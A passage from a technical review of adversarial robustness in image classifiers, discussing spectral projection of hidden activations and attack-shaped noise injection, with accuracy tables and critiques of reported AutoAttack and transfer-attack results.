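| Standard, on the robust data set of Ilyas and colleagues | 78.7% → 78.8% | 1.3% → 7.0% | 9.6% → 11.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% → 83.2% | 42.2% → 43.3% | 54.6% → 55.0% |
| TRADES | 81.2% → 80.7% | 51.9% → 53.5% | 59.9% → 61.3% |

The projection helped in every case, but the standard network still had almost no robustness. The low-scoring directions of the last hidden layer therefore account for little of a standard network's vulnerability. Most of it must come from the directions that the projection keeps, or from earlier layers turning small image changes into large changes along those directions.

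The spectrum dropped sharply after the tenth eigenvalue, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. Singh and colleagues connect this with *neural collapse*, the tendency of a network's last hidden activations to gather around one point per class late in training. If that is the cause, the large eigenvalues mostly describe the positions of the class means, and the projection removes variation within classes. We can then learn little from the large eigenvalues about the within-class covariance in the Gaussian theory.

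Applying the projection one layer earlier lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 42.2% to 36.1%. The effect of changing a spectrum depended on the layer, as it did in the experiments of Nassar and colleagues.

Singh and colleagues also tested the original networks on images perturbed for the projected ones. One network, trained with the attack-based Carlini–Wagner loss, had 40.0% accuracy on images perturbed for itself but only 3.9% on images perturbed for its projected version. They took this as a sign that the projected model is stronger. But both sets of perturbations stay within the same budget, so the original network's true robust accuracy is at most 3.9%, and the attack that gave 40.0% missed most of the harmful perturbations. The same attack could also be overstating the projected network's robustness.

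Singh and colleagues also tested the projection with AutoAttack, a stronger suite of four attacks that counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. For a large network trained with additional data, the projection raised accuracy from 59.5% to 60.7%. But one of the four attacks, run separately, lowered the projected network's accuracy to 60.2%. These results are inconsistent, because accuracy under the full suite cannot be higher than under any one of its attacks. Under that single attack, the projection raised accuracy by 0.03 percentage points. The benefit on the strongest networks is therefore close to zero or uncertain.

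### Noise with the covariance of an attack

In the Gaussian model, adding noise with variance τ to every input coordinate produces the robust Bayes weights. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tried a related idea inside a network and asked whether correlations in the noise matter.

Preble and colleagues trained a network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They attacked the training images and recorded how each attack shifted the activations of one layer. The covariance of these shifts shows which directions the attack affects most. They then added Gaussian noise with this covariance to the same layer and retrained the later layers on clean images with the noise switched on.

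They compared the full covariance with a diagonal version, which keeps each unit's variance but drops the correlations, and with an identity version, which gives every unit equal and independent noise. All three had the same average variance per unit. The table gives accuracy under AutoPGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, at a strength of 0.10. Each figure is an average over ten networks:

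| Layer with noise | Full covariance | Diagonal | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 49% | 56% | 50% |
| Second convolutional | 54% | 37% | 26% |

Correlated noise was clearly better than noise with a diagonal covariance in the second layer, but worse in the first.

Comparing the two kinds of noise at equal average variance is also not quite fair. In the two-feature example, an attack on the standard classifier moves the inputs almost entirely along the quiet coordinate. Noise with that attack's covariance turns the weights to the robust Bayes direction at an average variance of about 0.19 per coordinate, while equal noise in both coordinates needs 0.68. The full covariance may therefore do better partly because it puts a limited amount of noise where it has the most effect. Against medium and strong attacks, the largest amount of noise that Preble and colleagues tried worked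 best, so identity-covariance noise might have matched the full covariance if they had added still more, with some loss of clean accuracy.

Preble and colleagues also computed the covariance from images with random Gaussian noise instead of adversarial perturbations. Against AutoPGD, this gave slightly lower accuracy than the attack-based covariance at a strength of 0.04 (69% versus 72%) and higher accuracy at 0.18 (33% versus 25%).

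The Gaussian theory offers an explanation. A layer responds approximately linearly to small perturbations, so equal, independent noise on every pixel becomes correlated noise with unequal variances at the layer. Injecting noise with that covariance into the layer imitates equal noise on the input, the noise that produces Σ\* + τI. Noise with identity covariance in a hidden layer generally does not imitate equal input noise. Consistent with this, Preble and colleagues found that adding noise to the images worked about as well as structured noise against weak and moderate attacks, although structured noise in the second layer did better against strong ones.

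Random noise can also make a network look more robust than it is, because an attack that follows gradients gets a different gradient each time. The Square attack avoids gradients and uses only the network's outputs. The full covariance had an advantage against this attack only at the highest attack strengths, so noisy gradients may explain part of the AutoPGD result.

They cannot explain the results for motion blur, which involves no adversary. Noise based on how blur moves the activations gave 64% accuracy on heavily blurred images, compared with 29% for both the diagonal and identity versions and 30% without noise, so the improvement came from the correlations. However, noise based on one kind of natural distortion gave little protection against most others, whereas noise based on one gradient-based attack worked about equally well against the rest.
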